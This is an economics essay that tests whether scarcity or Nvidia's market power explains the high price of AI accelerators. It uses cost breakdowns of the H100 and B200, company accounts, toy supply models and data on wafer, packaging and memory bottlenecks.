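# Scarcity, market power and the price of AI chips, and what commodity pricing would change

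## The claim that scarcity inflates chip prices, and the terms needed to test it

The American company Nvidia sells most AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence. Each sells for tens of thousands of dollars, several times what it costs to make. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%. Gross margin is the share of the sale price left after the direct cost of the goods sold, so prices across everything the company sells averaged about four times that cost. Part of the gap between price and direct cost pays for research and other expenses. Part may exist because factories cannot make enough chips, and part may exist because buyers have few good alternatives to Nvidia. The size of each part matters for forecasting how cheap computing will become.

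Foyle, a commenter on LessWrong, attributed nearly all of the high price of Nvidia's chips to scarcity. The comment appears under *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post that plots how much computation a dollar has bought since 1900 and argues that the improvement keeps speeding up. Foyle wrote that Nvidia's prices were "highly distorted by scarcity" and that its margins were reportedly 80–90% of the sale price. Foyle estimated that each dollar would buy about ten times as many operations per second if the chips became commodities, with prices no longer affected by scarcity, because the hardware costs only about $3,500 to manufacture.

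Foyle took the margin from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs*. The article repeats an estimate by the financial firm Raymond James that each H100, Nvidia's leading accelerator in 2023, cost the company $3,320, against a street price of $25,000 to $30,000. Barron's writer Tae Kim had posted the estimate on social media on 16 August 2023, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H100 GPU sells like hot cakes with high profit margins* (2023). The headline gives profit as a percentage of cost, but as a share of the price the margin is 87 to 89%, which fits Foyle's range.

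AI chips were in short supply. In the same month, AIwire (2023) reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, could barely meet demand, and Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had apparently sold out of its AI products until 2024.

### What the replies got right

One reader answered that the $3,320 might cover only the bare die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer. A finished chip also needs packaging, and every unit must be tested because some are defective. The estimate left out research and development too, which is a more serious omission. The complaint about the bare die may be too harsh, since Tom's Hardware describes the estimate as including components on the board, though its writer could not tell how deep the analysis went. *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts memory,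 packaging and assembly for that newer Nvidia chip and still puts the chip-level margin at about 80%.

The reader used company accounts to check how much such expenses matter. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, Nvidia took in $61 billion. It spent $17 billion on the direct cost of its goods and $9 billion on research, and had $33 billion left as operating income. If Nvidia had given up all $33 billion by charging less for the same goods, its prices would have fallen by a little over half, and performance per dollar would have roughly doubled. That is a big change, but far less than tenfold. For the year before, the reader gave a profit of $4 billion on revenue of $27 billion, so giving up the profit would have cut prices by only about 15%.

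The reader also brought in AMD, a rival chip designer. The post had used AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card for games, as the recent high point on the price-performance curve. AMD's operating income in 2023 was only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion, so the reader saw little room for AMD to charge less. AMD (2024) confirms the figure, but it comes after $2.8 billion of accounting charges for past acquisitions and $1.4 billion of pay in shares, which have little to do with the price of a graphics card. Before such charges, AMD's Gaming segment, which includes graphics cards for games and custom chips, earned $971 million on revenue of $6.2 billion. On those numbers, AMD could have cut its gaming prices by about 16% before losing money. The reader's point therefore holds for the RX 7600, though less strongly, but it is little evidence about accelerators, which AMD had only begun to sell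 in quantity. AMD's finances have also changed since then. For the second quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) reported operating income of $2.0 billion on revenue of $11.5 billion, with a gross margin of 54%.

The most useful part of the reply may be its comparison with the tyre maker Goodyear, which spent $17 billion of its $20 billion revenue on the direct cost of its goods and listed no research expense. The reader suggested that chip companies might cut their costs to manufacturing alone if silicon technology someday stopped improving. Until then, somebody has to pay for designing the next chip, and Foyle's calculation of the H100's price leaves that cost out.

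### What performance per dollar measures

Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images. Google's TPU is another kind of accelerator, designed for AI from the start. These chips suit AI because the work is repetitive. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the core of AI computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the resulting grid can be calculated independently of the others, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on many entries at once.

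A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of this arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. Multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers and adding a third takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 FLOP. Each of Nvidia's first specialised "Tensor Cores", introduced in 2017, did all of that in one tick of the chip's clock. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can do each second, and one teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is a trillion FLOP/s.

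Performance per dollar is a chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its purchase price. Dollars per FLOP, the form Foyle used, is the inverse. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts the price for inflation and leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings. It also uses the theoretical peak, which real programs seldom reach.

The answer depends heavily on which operations one counts. Numbers stored in fewer bits are less precise, but a chip can process them faster. Recent Nvidia chips also have a feature called structured sparsity, which doubles the peak rate by skipping zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The table gives the answer for the H100 at the post's price of $30,603 and at Foyle's manufacturing cost of $3,500. The peak rates come from the post and its comments, except the one in the middle row,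 which is half the sparse rate.

| H100 arithmetic counted | Peak TFLOP/s | Billion FLOP/s per dollar at $30,603 | Billion FLOP/s per dollar at $3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 129 | 1,131 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 | 65 | 565 |
| 32-bit, general-purpose units | 67 | 2.2 | 19 |

Foyle's result, more than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for $1,000, is the top right-hand figure, and it requires both 8-bit numbers and sparsity. Another commenter had already pointed out that the post's H100 figure seemed to be the sparse one. The ratio between the two price columns is a little under nine in every row, so the choice of arithmetic does not affect the "order of magnitude", but it does affect comparisons between chips. Our World in Data counts 32-bit operations. By that measure, the RX 7600, a cheap gaming card, delivers about 80 billion FLOP/s per dollar, and an H100 sold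 at $3,500 would still deliver far less. Buyers pay for the H100 largely because of its memory and its fast 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, which a 32-bit measure doesn't count.

### Which price, and who pays it

"The price of a chip" can refer to three different amounts. The purchase price is what a buyer pays for the chip or module, and it can be hard to determine. Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for the company's Blackwell generation, and later said that pricing would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip.

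The rental price is what a user pays a cloud provider for one chip for one hour. *NVIDIA B200 Price 2026* (2026), by the cloud company Spheron, listed the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $10.17 an hour on 16 November 2026. It gave a June price of about $14.24 for the same chip at Amazon's cloud service. A year of continuous use at the lower rate costs about $89,000, more than twice Huang's upper figure. But the rent also has to cover the server around the chip, the network, the electricity, the hours when nobody rents the chip, and the provider's profit.

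A cloud company's internal procurement cost is what it spends to obtain a chip. This may be a negotiated price that outsiders never see. If the company designs its own accelerators, as Google does, the cost is what it pays the manufacturers, and there may be no sale price at all. For this reason, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) had to estimate production costs for Google's TPUs, although it used historical prices for GPUs. Repeating the analysis with public rental rates gave training costs about twice as large on average. Foyle's tenfold jump also mixes two kinds of price, because it places a manufacturing cost on a curve of purchase prices.

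An AI chip passes through several companies before developers can use it, and each company charges the next. Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC's foundry, or chip factory, etches the design into silicon wafers. Memory makers such as SK Hynix supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one package, and TSMC's version of this step is called CoWoS. The research firm SemiAnalysis traced the remaining steps for the H100s of 2023. Foxconn built the packaged chips into modules, and Wistron assembled eight modules on a tested baseboard. Nvidia sold the boards to server makers such as Super Micro four to five months after production had started. Nvidia could book its revenue in July, and the cloud company CoreWeave could start renting the finished servers to AI developers in November.

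Nvidia's costs include the prices it pays TSMC and the memory makers, and those prices may include large profits. If memory is scarce, some of the extra money that chip buyers pay because of scarcity goes to the memory makers, and Nvidia records it as an expense.

### Cost, scarcity and market power

Foyle's comment treats three different reasons for a high price as one. An invented example helps separate them. Suppose the marginal cost of an accelerator, the cost of making one more, is $6,000, and accelerators sell for $30,000.

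Suppose ten companies sell identical accelerators, and buyers would take three million of them at $6,000 each. Packaging plants can finish only one million this year. Each company can sell all its chips for more than $6,000, so the price rises until buyers want only one million, which might happen at $30,000. The extra $24,000 per chip is a scarcity rent. It arises because output cannot increase in time, and it would exist however many sellers competed.

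If the plants had ample capacity but one company sold the only accelerator that runs its customers' software well, that company could still charge $30,000, even though it would sell fewer chips and leave some capacity idle. The $24,000 would then reflect market power, a seller's ability to keep its price above marginal cost because buyers lack good substitutes.

An outsider would see the same price, cost and 80% margin whether scarcity or market power made the chip expensive, so the cause cannot be identified from the margin alone. Observers who agree about Nvidia's margin have disagreed about its cause. SemiAnalysis put the H100's gross margin above 85%, in line with Foyle's range, and attributed it to Nvidia's "supreme pricing power".

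Designing a chip costs the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so research is a real cost but not part of the marginal cost. A company that always sold at marginal cost would never recover it. In a real company, some of what looks like rent in the example would pay engineers.

A commodity is a good whose units are interchangeable and sold by competing suppliers, so no seller sets the price. Turning accelerators into commodities would therefore remove market power, but it would not by itself end scarcity. Wheat is a commodity, and it still becomes expensive after a bad harvest. Foyle's phrase about chips "commodified to the point that scarcity didn't influence price" describes two separate changes, and one could easily happen without the other.

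Scarcity and market power also have different remedies. More factories, packaging lines and memory plants would reduce the scarcity rent, but a dominant seller could still charge well above cost. More competitors would reduce market power, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD's and Intel's best GPUs have narrowed the performance gap with Nvidia's, though not by enough to threaten its dominance. But new competitors may need the same packaging capacity as existing chipmakers. Epoch AI, in its work on the B200, assumes that Nvidia takes between 63 and 70% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. If those lines are already full and a new rival needs the same kind of packaging, each chip it makes displaces one of another company's. Buyers would have more suppliers to choose from but the same number of chips, so the price might hardly change until someone built another plant.

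## What an accelerator costs to make, and where the rest of its price goes

Nvidia does not publish what its chips cost to make, so outsiders have to estimate it by adding up the costs of the parts. Epoch AI did this for the B200 and got about $6,400 per module. The module is the finished chip with its memory, mounted on a circuit board with the parts that supply its power.

| Part of a B200 module | Estimated cost | Main assumption |
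|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | $14–17 per gigabyte |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue |
| Memory and dies lost when packaging fails | about $1,000 | 65–95% of packages work |
| Two processor dies | $900 | $17,000 per wafer; 40–70% of dies work |
| Circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | about $500 | What remains of the $6,400 |

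The processor dies do the arithmetic, but they account for less than 15% of the cost. Memory costs about three times as much. The chip needs a lot of very fast memory because the dies would otherwise be idle much of the time, waiting for data.

The cost of a working die depends heavily on the yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. A 12-inch wafer has room for roughly 64 dies as large as the B200's, which measure about 800 square millimetres each. If 60% of them work, a $17,000 wafer gives about 38 good dies, each costing about $450, or about $900 for the two in a B200.

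A failure during packaging costs much more, because Nvidia has already paid for working dies and memory that can't be recovered from a bad package. To account for this, Epoch AI divides the combined cost of the dies and memory, $3,800, by the packaging yield. If 80% of packages work, Nvidia must buy $4,750 worth of these parts for every good module, so failures add $950. The true figure could be anywhere from $420 to $1,700, since early Blackwell packages failed often and later ones less so. Memory makes up about three quarters of the loss. Including this waste, memory costs nearly $3,700 per good module, well over half the total.

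Epoch AI does not adjust the other parts in this way. Its packaging figure is already TSMC's revenue divided by the number of good packages, and workers mount the board components only after a package has passed its tests.

Most of these inputs are trade secrets, so Epoch AI gave each one a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from the ranges many times and adds up the cost for each draw. The packaging figure needs the most guesswork. Epoch AI estimated how much of TSMC's revenue comes from CoWoS, assigned part of that to Nvidia, and divided the result among 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips. Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity may understate its share of the spending, because Blackwell packages are unusually large and complex, so the simulation allows for Nvidia paying up to 30% more than its share of capacity would suggest. A 30% error in the packaging cost would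 change the total by only about $330.

The $6,400 production cost excludes research, software, networking equipment and the server around the module. It is roughly Nvidia's marginal cost of a B200. Huang quoted $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell chip, so selling a B200 at production cost would cut its price by a factor of about 5 to 6.

### The H100, and chips newer than the B200

Epoch AI's B200 figures allow a rough check of Raymond James's $3,320 estimate for the older H100. The H100 has one processor die, similar in size to a B200 die, and 80 GB of memory. The die would cost about $450 and the memory $1,200, at $15 per gigabyte. Allowing for the same packaging losses, those parts come to about $2,050. That leaves about $1,250 for packaging, the board and assembly, compared with about $1,600 for the more complicated B200.

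So $3,320 is a believable cost for a complete H100 module, but much too high for the bare die alone, which one LessWrong reader thought the figure might cover. However, memory prices were probably different in 2023, and H100 packages probably failed less often.

The ratio of price to production cost has fallen since then. At its 2023 street price, an H100 sold for 7.5 to 9 times Raymond James's estimate of its production cost, while a B200 sells for 4.7 to 6.3 times Epoch AI's estimate. The estimated production cost nearly doubled between the two chips, but the price rose by only about a quarter. Some of the increase in estimated cost may come from differences in the analysts' methods, but much of it must come from the design, because a B200 has twice as many dies and 2.4 times as much memory.

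Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists 288 GB of memory for the newer B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip. That is 96 GB more than the B200 has, and at the B200's memory price and packaging yield, it would add $1,800 to the cost. Epoch AI also assumes that packaging costs 25–40% more for the upgraded chip. A B300 would then cost roughly $8,500 to make.

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 for the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon combined. The later figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in the separate cost estimates all shifted it in the same direction.

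Memory prices rose again in 2026. On the assumptions above, each extra dollar per gigabyte adds $240 to the cost of making a B200, including the memory lost in packaging. If the price of memory doubled from $15 to $30 per gigabyte, the module would cost about $10,000 to make. Selling it at cost would then reduce its price, now $30,000 to $40,000, by a factor of only 3 to 4.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, went on sale in the second half of 2026. Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia gave neither the number of systems shipped nor their average price. On its August call with investors, Nvidia did say that for each gigawatt of data centre (a gigawatt is the output of a large power station), it can earn about $18 billion with the H100's generation, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA)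 Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026).

These amounts give only a rough idea of cost, because they are prices and Rubin's also covers more kinds of product, including Nvidia's own central processors. If Blackwell systems earn a gross margin of 75% and Rubin systems earn the 71–72% that Nvidia expects for the whole company next quarter, the direct cost per gigawatt is about $6 billion for Blackwell and about $11 billion for Rubin. Nvidia does not report a separate margin for Rubin, so the Rubin estimate could be far off.

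### What Nvidia's accounts allow

Unlike a production estimate, which covers one module, Nvidia's accounts cover all the company's sales and spending. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion. Of every $100 it took in, about $25 paid the direct cost of the goods and $8 paid operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration. The other $67 was operating income, the profit before tax, interest and investment gains.

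Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8% is lower than the roughly 80% that Epoch AI calculates for a B200 alone. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, and the other parts of those systems probably earn lower margins. These other parts are a large expense. Epoch AI estimates that components for all the accelerators of the four big designers cost about $52 billion in 2025, excluding networking, host processors and other rack equipment. Nvidia alone reported $45 billion of direct costs in its quarterly filing for the nine months to October 2025. Some of that went on gaming cards and other products, but much of it must have paid for equipment around the accelerators.

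Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter implies a smaller possible price cut. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reprints the forecast of $130 billion in revenue, give or take 3%, a gross margin of 71–72%, and operating expenses of about $11 billion. At the middle of the margin range, the goods would cost Nvidia $37 billion, and operating expenses would bring the total to $48 billion. Nvidia could therefore break even by selling the same goods for $48 billion, cutting their price by a factor of about 2.7.

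| What the lower price would still cover | Price fall, quarter to October 2026 | Price fall, next quarter's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of goods only | 4.0 times | 3.5 times |
| Direct cost and operating expenses | 3.0 times | 2.7 times |

The table assumes that Nvidia sells the same quantity at the lower price. The forecast quarter is a week longer than usual, but the extra week adds to both revenue and expenses, so it should hardly affect the ratio. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the November call with investors, adds that the expenses include some costs of the company's leadership change.

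If Nvidia sold a B200 module for the cost of its parts, the price would fall by a factor of 5 to 6. Prices across its whole product range could fall by a factor of only 2.7 if they still had to cover the pay of its engineers and sales staff. Neither cut would allow the tenfold improvement that Foyle expected.

The forecast margin is lower mainly because memory has become more expensive. On the August call, according to FactSet's transcript, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said the increases had exceeded Nvidia's expectations and would continue into 2027. Nvidia expected its margin to be lowest in the quarter ending in January 2027 and then settle at 72–73% as its own price increases took effect. It repeated that forecast in November.

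If Nvidia kept its October margin on $130 billion of revenue, its direct costs would be about $4.3 billion lower than the forecast implies. Most of that difference presumably goes to memory makers. Customers save nothing from the lower margin, and they will pay more once Nvidia's own price increases take effect. Nvidia's margin can therefore fall while accelerator prices rise, and the 2.7-times figure is smaller than the 3.0-times figure partly because other companies now collect some of the money.

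### The profits inside Nvidia's costs

Epoch AI's $6,400 figure is based on the prices Nvidia pays for wafers, memory and packaging, so it includes the suppliers' large profits. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC kept 51% of its revenue as operating profit, and SK Hynix kept 47%. The memory price increases of 2026 have probably raised SK Hynix's margin since then.

Markups at successive companies multiply, so two companies that each take an ordinary-looking share of a price can together raise it far above the cost of manufacturing. Suppose a memory maker spends $50 on a part and sells it to Nvidia for $100. If Nvidia prices its product to earn a 75% gross margin, that part accounts for $400 of what the customer pays. The memory maker has doubled the original $50 and Nvidia has quadrupled the result, so the customer pays eight times what the part cost to make. Nvidia does not have to apply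 the same markup to every part, and its forecast shows that it has not passed on the whole increase in memory prices so far.

About $5,900 of the $6,400 that a B200 costs to make pays for dies, memory and packaging. If the companies that supply them keep half of that as profit, their profit is about $2,950 per B200, and the cost without it is about $3,450. Nvidia's selling price is 9 to 12 times that amount. Foyle's factor of ten is therefore possible for a B200, but only if Nvidia and all its main suppliers gave up their entire profit and Nvidia's customers paid nothing for research. The calculation assumes that TSMC and SK Hynix earn the same margin on AI parts as on the rest of their business, though their margins on scarce accelerator parts may well be higher.

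For Nvidia as a whole, the effect is smaller. If suppliers kept half of the $37 billion in direct costs forecast for next quarter as profit, removing their profit and Nvidia's would allow prices to fall by a factor of about 4.4 instead of 2.7. Half is probably too high, because Nvidia also buys circuit boards, cables, cooling parts and assembly work from companies with much lower profit margins than TSMC.

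Suppliers could not give up all this profit for long. TSMC and SK Hynix own factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Their operating profit is what remains after deducting the cost of each factory, spread over several years, but before any return to the investors who financed it. If operating profit stayed at zero, investors would have no reason to finance the next factory. Some of the suppliers' profit is therefore a real cost of making chips, and the rest is rent from scarcity or market power.

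Nvidia needs this allowance less because other companies do most of its manufacturing. It still held $32 billion of parts and finished goods in July 2026. A 10% annual return on that inventory would be $0.8 billion a quarter, or about 1% of the operating income Nvidia reported in October.

### Whether research belongs in a competitive price

Research and development is Nvidia's biggest operating expense. In its filing for the quarter to October 2025, the company reported spending $4.7 billion on it and $1.1 billion on sales, administration and the like. If research still made up four fifths of operating expenses in the quarter to October 2026, it cost about $7.4 billion, or a little over 6% of revenue.

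The estimated research bill is small beside Nvidia's profit. In the same quarter the company spent nearly four times as much, $28.1 billion, on dividends and share buybacks. Research spending is too small to explain why an accelerator costs several times as much as its parts, but it considerably affects how far the price could fall. If Nvidia had charged only enough to cover its direct costs and its expenses other than research, its prices in the October quarter could have been lower by a factor of about 3.7. Including research reduces that factor to 3.0.

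The argument for leaving research out is that the money has already been spent. A company with unsold chips would rather sell them for slightly more than production cost than not at all. If several companies with similar chips all had stock to clear, competition could push the price down to roughly the cost of the parts, even if that didn't cover the research.

That price would not pay for designing the next chip, so performance per dollar would jump once and then improve more slowly or stop improving. The 2.7-times figure, which uses a price that covers research, is therefore more useful than the 5-to-6-times figure for forecasting the long-run trend.

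Even a price 2.7 times lower may be too optimistic if many companies each design their own accelerator. Nvidia pays for its research once and spreads the cost over more than $100 billion of sales each quarter. Suppose five companies split those sales equally and each had the same operating expenses as Nvidia in the October quarter, $9.2 billion. Together they would need $46 billion for operating expenses and $29 billion for the direct costs of the goods, so their prices could be only about 1.5 times lower than Nvidia's. With ten such companies, operating expenses and direct costs would exceed the revenue.

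Rivals might spend less on research, and cheaper chips would sell in larger numbers, which would spread the research cost over more units. Competing companies could also all make the same design, as makers of generic drugs do, so that the industry pays for it only once. A large buyer could fund that design, as Google already does with its TPUs, but part of the cost of computing would then move from the price of the chip to the buyer's research budget, which a measure based on purchase price would not include.

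## How limited production capacity sets a price

If Nvidia cut its prices to a third, more people would want its chips, but factories could not quickly make more of them. The chips would then have to be rationed by something other than cost. Most markets ration by price, which rises until buyers want only as much as is available.

### A market with a fixed number of chips

Suppose yearly demand for accelerators follows P = 100 − 5Q, where P is the price in thousands of dollars and Q is the number sold in millions. Nobody buys at $100,000, and every $5,000 off the price adds a million sales. Each chip has a marginal cost of $8,000.

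If many companies sell identical chips and have plenty of capacity, any company that charges more than $8,000 loses its customers to a cheaper rival. The price falls to $8,000, and customers buy 18.4 million chips.

Now suppose the factories can make only 6 million chips. At $8,000, buyers would want about three times that many, so those who value the chips most offer more. The market clears at $70,000, because 100 − 5 × 6 = 70. The sellers still compete and none is holding chips back, but each chip earns a scarcity rent of $62,000.

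That $62,000 is also the value of one more unit of capacity, which would let someone spend $8,000 to make a chip that a buyer values at $70,000. Economists call this value a shadow price. It falls to $32,000 if capacity grows to 12 million, and to zero at 18.4 million.

To sell more chips, a monopolist must lower the price for everybody, including buyers who would have paid more. A small competitor can ignore this effect. The monopolist's revenue is 100Q − 5Q², so one more chip adds 100 − 10Q to revenue. It stops expanding sales when this equals its marginal cost of 8, at 9.2 million chips and a price of $54,000.

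| Capacity (millions of chips) | Price with many competitors | Price with a monopolist | Capacity the monopolist leaves idle (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $70,000 | $70,000 | 0 |
| 9.2 | $54,000 | $54,000 | 0 |
| 12 | $40,000 | $54,000 | 2.8 |
| 18.4 | $8,000 | $54,000 | 9.2 |

Breaking up the monopoly therefore lowers the price only if capacity exceeds 9.2 million chips, the number the monopolist would choose to sell. With capacity for 6 million, the monopolist already sells every chip it can make, and the firms that replaced it could not sell more.

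The threshold depends on demand. Suppose capacity is 10 million chips and an AI boom makes every buyer willing to pay $20,000 more. Before the boom, the monopolist leaves some capacity idle and charges $54,000, whereas competitors would charge $50,000. During the boom, it would like to sell 11.2 million chips, so it uses all its capacity and charges $70,000, the same as competitors would. A company's market power may therefore not affect the price until a boom ends.

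Market power can also contribute to the shortage. With capacity for 6 million chips, one more chip would earn the monopolist $32,000 rather than $62,000, because selling it slightly lowers the price of all the others. The monopolist therefore has less reason than competing companies to pay for a new factory, and it would never pay for capacity beyond 9.2 million chips. Nvidia doesn't own the factories, but TSMC plans its capacity with its customers, so Nvidia's orders affect how much TSMC builds.

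### Why the scarcest input collects the rent

An accelerator needs processor dies, memory and packaging, and extra supplies of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The scarcest of them limits how many chips companies can finish, as the US think tank IFP points out in its report *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

In the example, suppose there are enough wafers for 10 million chips, enough memory for 7 million and enough packaging capacity for 6 million. The wafer and memory makers have spare capacity, so if they compete for orders, their prices stay near cost. Every chip designer needs packaging and would pay up to $62,000 extra for the capacity to package one more chip. The packaging companies can therefore collect the whole rent.

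If those companies then expand to 9 million, output rises only to 7 million, because memory runs out. The price of a chip falls to $65,000, and the remaining rent of $57,000 goes to the memory makers. Packaging is now plentiful, so its price drops to its cost, even though demand for chips hasn't changed.

*Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (Pyltsov and Zeng, 2026) shows the same shift in a small simulation of three data centres on a test power grid. Normally, answering chat requests costs $0.007 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), almost entirely for energy. When 60% of the GPUs at one site fail, the price there rises to $0.40, mainly because of a charge for scarce GPUs. If the GPUs work but the site's power supply falls from 25 to 10 megawatts, the price rises to $0.316, mainly because of a charge for power. Pyltsov and Zeng note that such prices do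 not recover the cost of building the data centre.

The supplier of the scarcest input collects the full $62,000 only if companies compete at the other stages. If a single company designed all the usable chips, a packaging company would have nobody else to sell to, and the two would have to bargain over how to split the money. Nvidia and TSMC are in a somewhat similar position, although TSMC has other large customers.

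### Leading-edge wafers

Several inputs have been scarce at once. The table combines news reports on packaging with estimates from IFP, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and SemiAnalysis's *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026). The time to build a new wafer factory comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy.

| Input | Capacity | Use | Time needed to expand | Nvidia's share in 2025 |
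|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 140,000–200,000 3 nm wafers a month at TSMC by the end of 2026 | Forecast of over 100% for late 2026 | 1.6–2.2 years to build a factory | 7.4% of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers |
| CoWoS packaging | 90,000–130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 | Four AI chip designers took 84% in late 2025 | At least 7–9 months to get equipment | 58.5% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $11.2 billion of sales in the last quarter of 2025 | The same four designers took 97% in that quarter | New SK Hynix and Micron factories in 2027 at the earliest | 69.3% |

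The labels 3 nm and 5 nm refer to generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers. In 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about a tenth of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm output for AI chips, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four combined. AI chip designers could therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, even if total output stayed the same.

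They have less room to do that now. Blackwell uses the 5 nm family, but Rubin and the newest Google and Amazon chips use 3 nm. According to a SemiAnalysis estimate that IFP cites, AI will take about 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave few wafers to take from other customers.

In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, put demand for 3 nm wafers at three times capacity. That is demand at the price TSMC charges. Buyers in the worked example also want three times the available chips at $8,000, but the queue disappears at $70,000. A long queue therefore suggests that TSMC charges less than the market-clearing price, though customers may also exaggerate their orders when they expect to receive only part of them.

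Some customers reportedly offered TSMC double the regular price for wafers. Doubling the wafer price would add about $1,100 to the cost of a B200, including the dies lost in packaging. Nvidia would lose far more if it could not get the wafers, because it earns $23,600 to $33,600 above the production cost on each B200.

More wafers will take years to arrive. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said developing a new generation of technology, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Adding factories for an existing generation is quicker, though TSMC does not usually do this once a generation has reached its planned size. On the October call, transcribed by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 in *台积电法说会* (2026), Wei said TSMC would start 3 nm production at a new factory in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona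 in the third quarter of 2027, and at another Tainan factory and one in Japan in 2028.

In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers. IFP reports that the two generations share 85–90% of their tools. The conversion adds capacity for Rubin but takes it from the 5 nm family that Blackwell uses.

Two reports of the October call differ on whether the shortage will worsen, though neither suggests that it will end soon. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, writes that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. But 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports Wei as saying that he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

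### Advanced packaging

Packaging capacity has grown much faster. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later. It estimates 90,000–110,000 for the end of 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), based on a Taiwanese news report, gives 130,000 for the same date and a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Chen (2026) describes the figure in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* as market chatter, so the exact pace of growth is uncertain.

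Packaging is also cheaper to expand than wafer production. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, with 70–80% going to advanced wafer production and 10–20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined.

Even so, demand has kept up. Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that it was still short in September.

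IFP reports that Nvidia, which orders far ahead, booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, for 2026, more than half of TSMC's expected output. In late 2025, TSMC reportedly could not give Google, one of Nvidia's rivals, all the packaging capacity it wanted. The bank Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share to fall in 2027 as AMD uses more CoWoS, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026).

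TSMC does not seem to be collecting much of the rent from packaging. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (2026) describes an unconfirmed plan to raise its CoWoS packaging prices by up to 20%. That would add about $220 to the cost of a B200, less than 1% of its selling price.

### High-bandwidth memory

The tightest limit moved from packaging to memory during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four AI chip designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83–86% from the spring onward, as TSMC expanded capacity. Their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

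Newer AI chips need much more memory. US export restrictions reduced Chinese purchases of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from December 2024, which left more for American designers. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from 46% to 69% in a year.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because Epoch AI cannot tell unused capacity from purchases by companies it doesn't track. The CoWoS figure also averages two versions of the technology. The older one had spare inventory in mid-2025, while the version that Blackwell needs remained in short supply.

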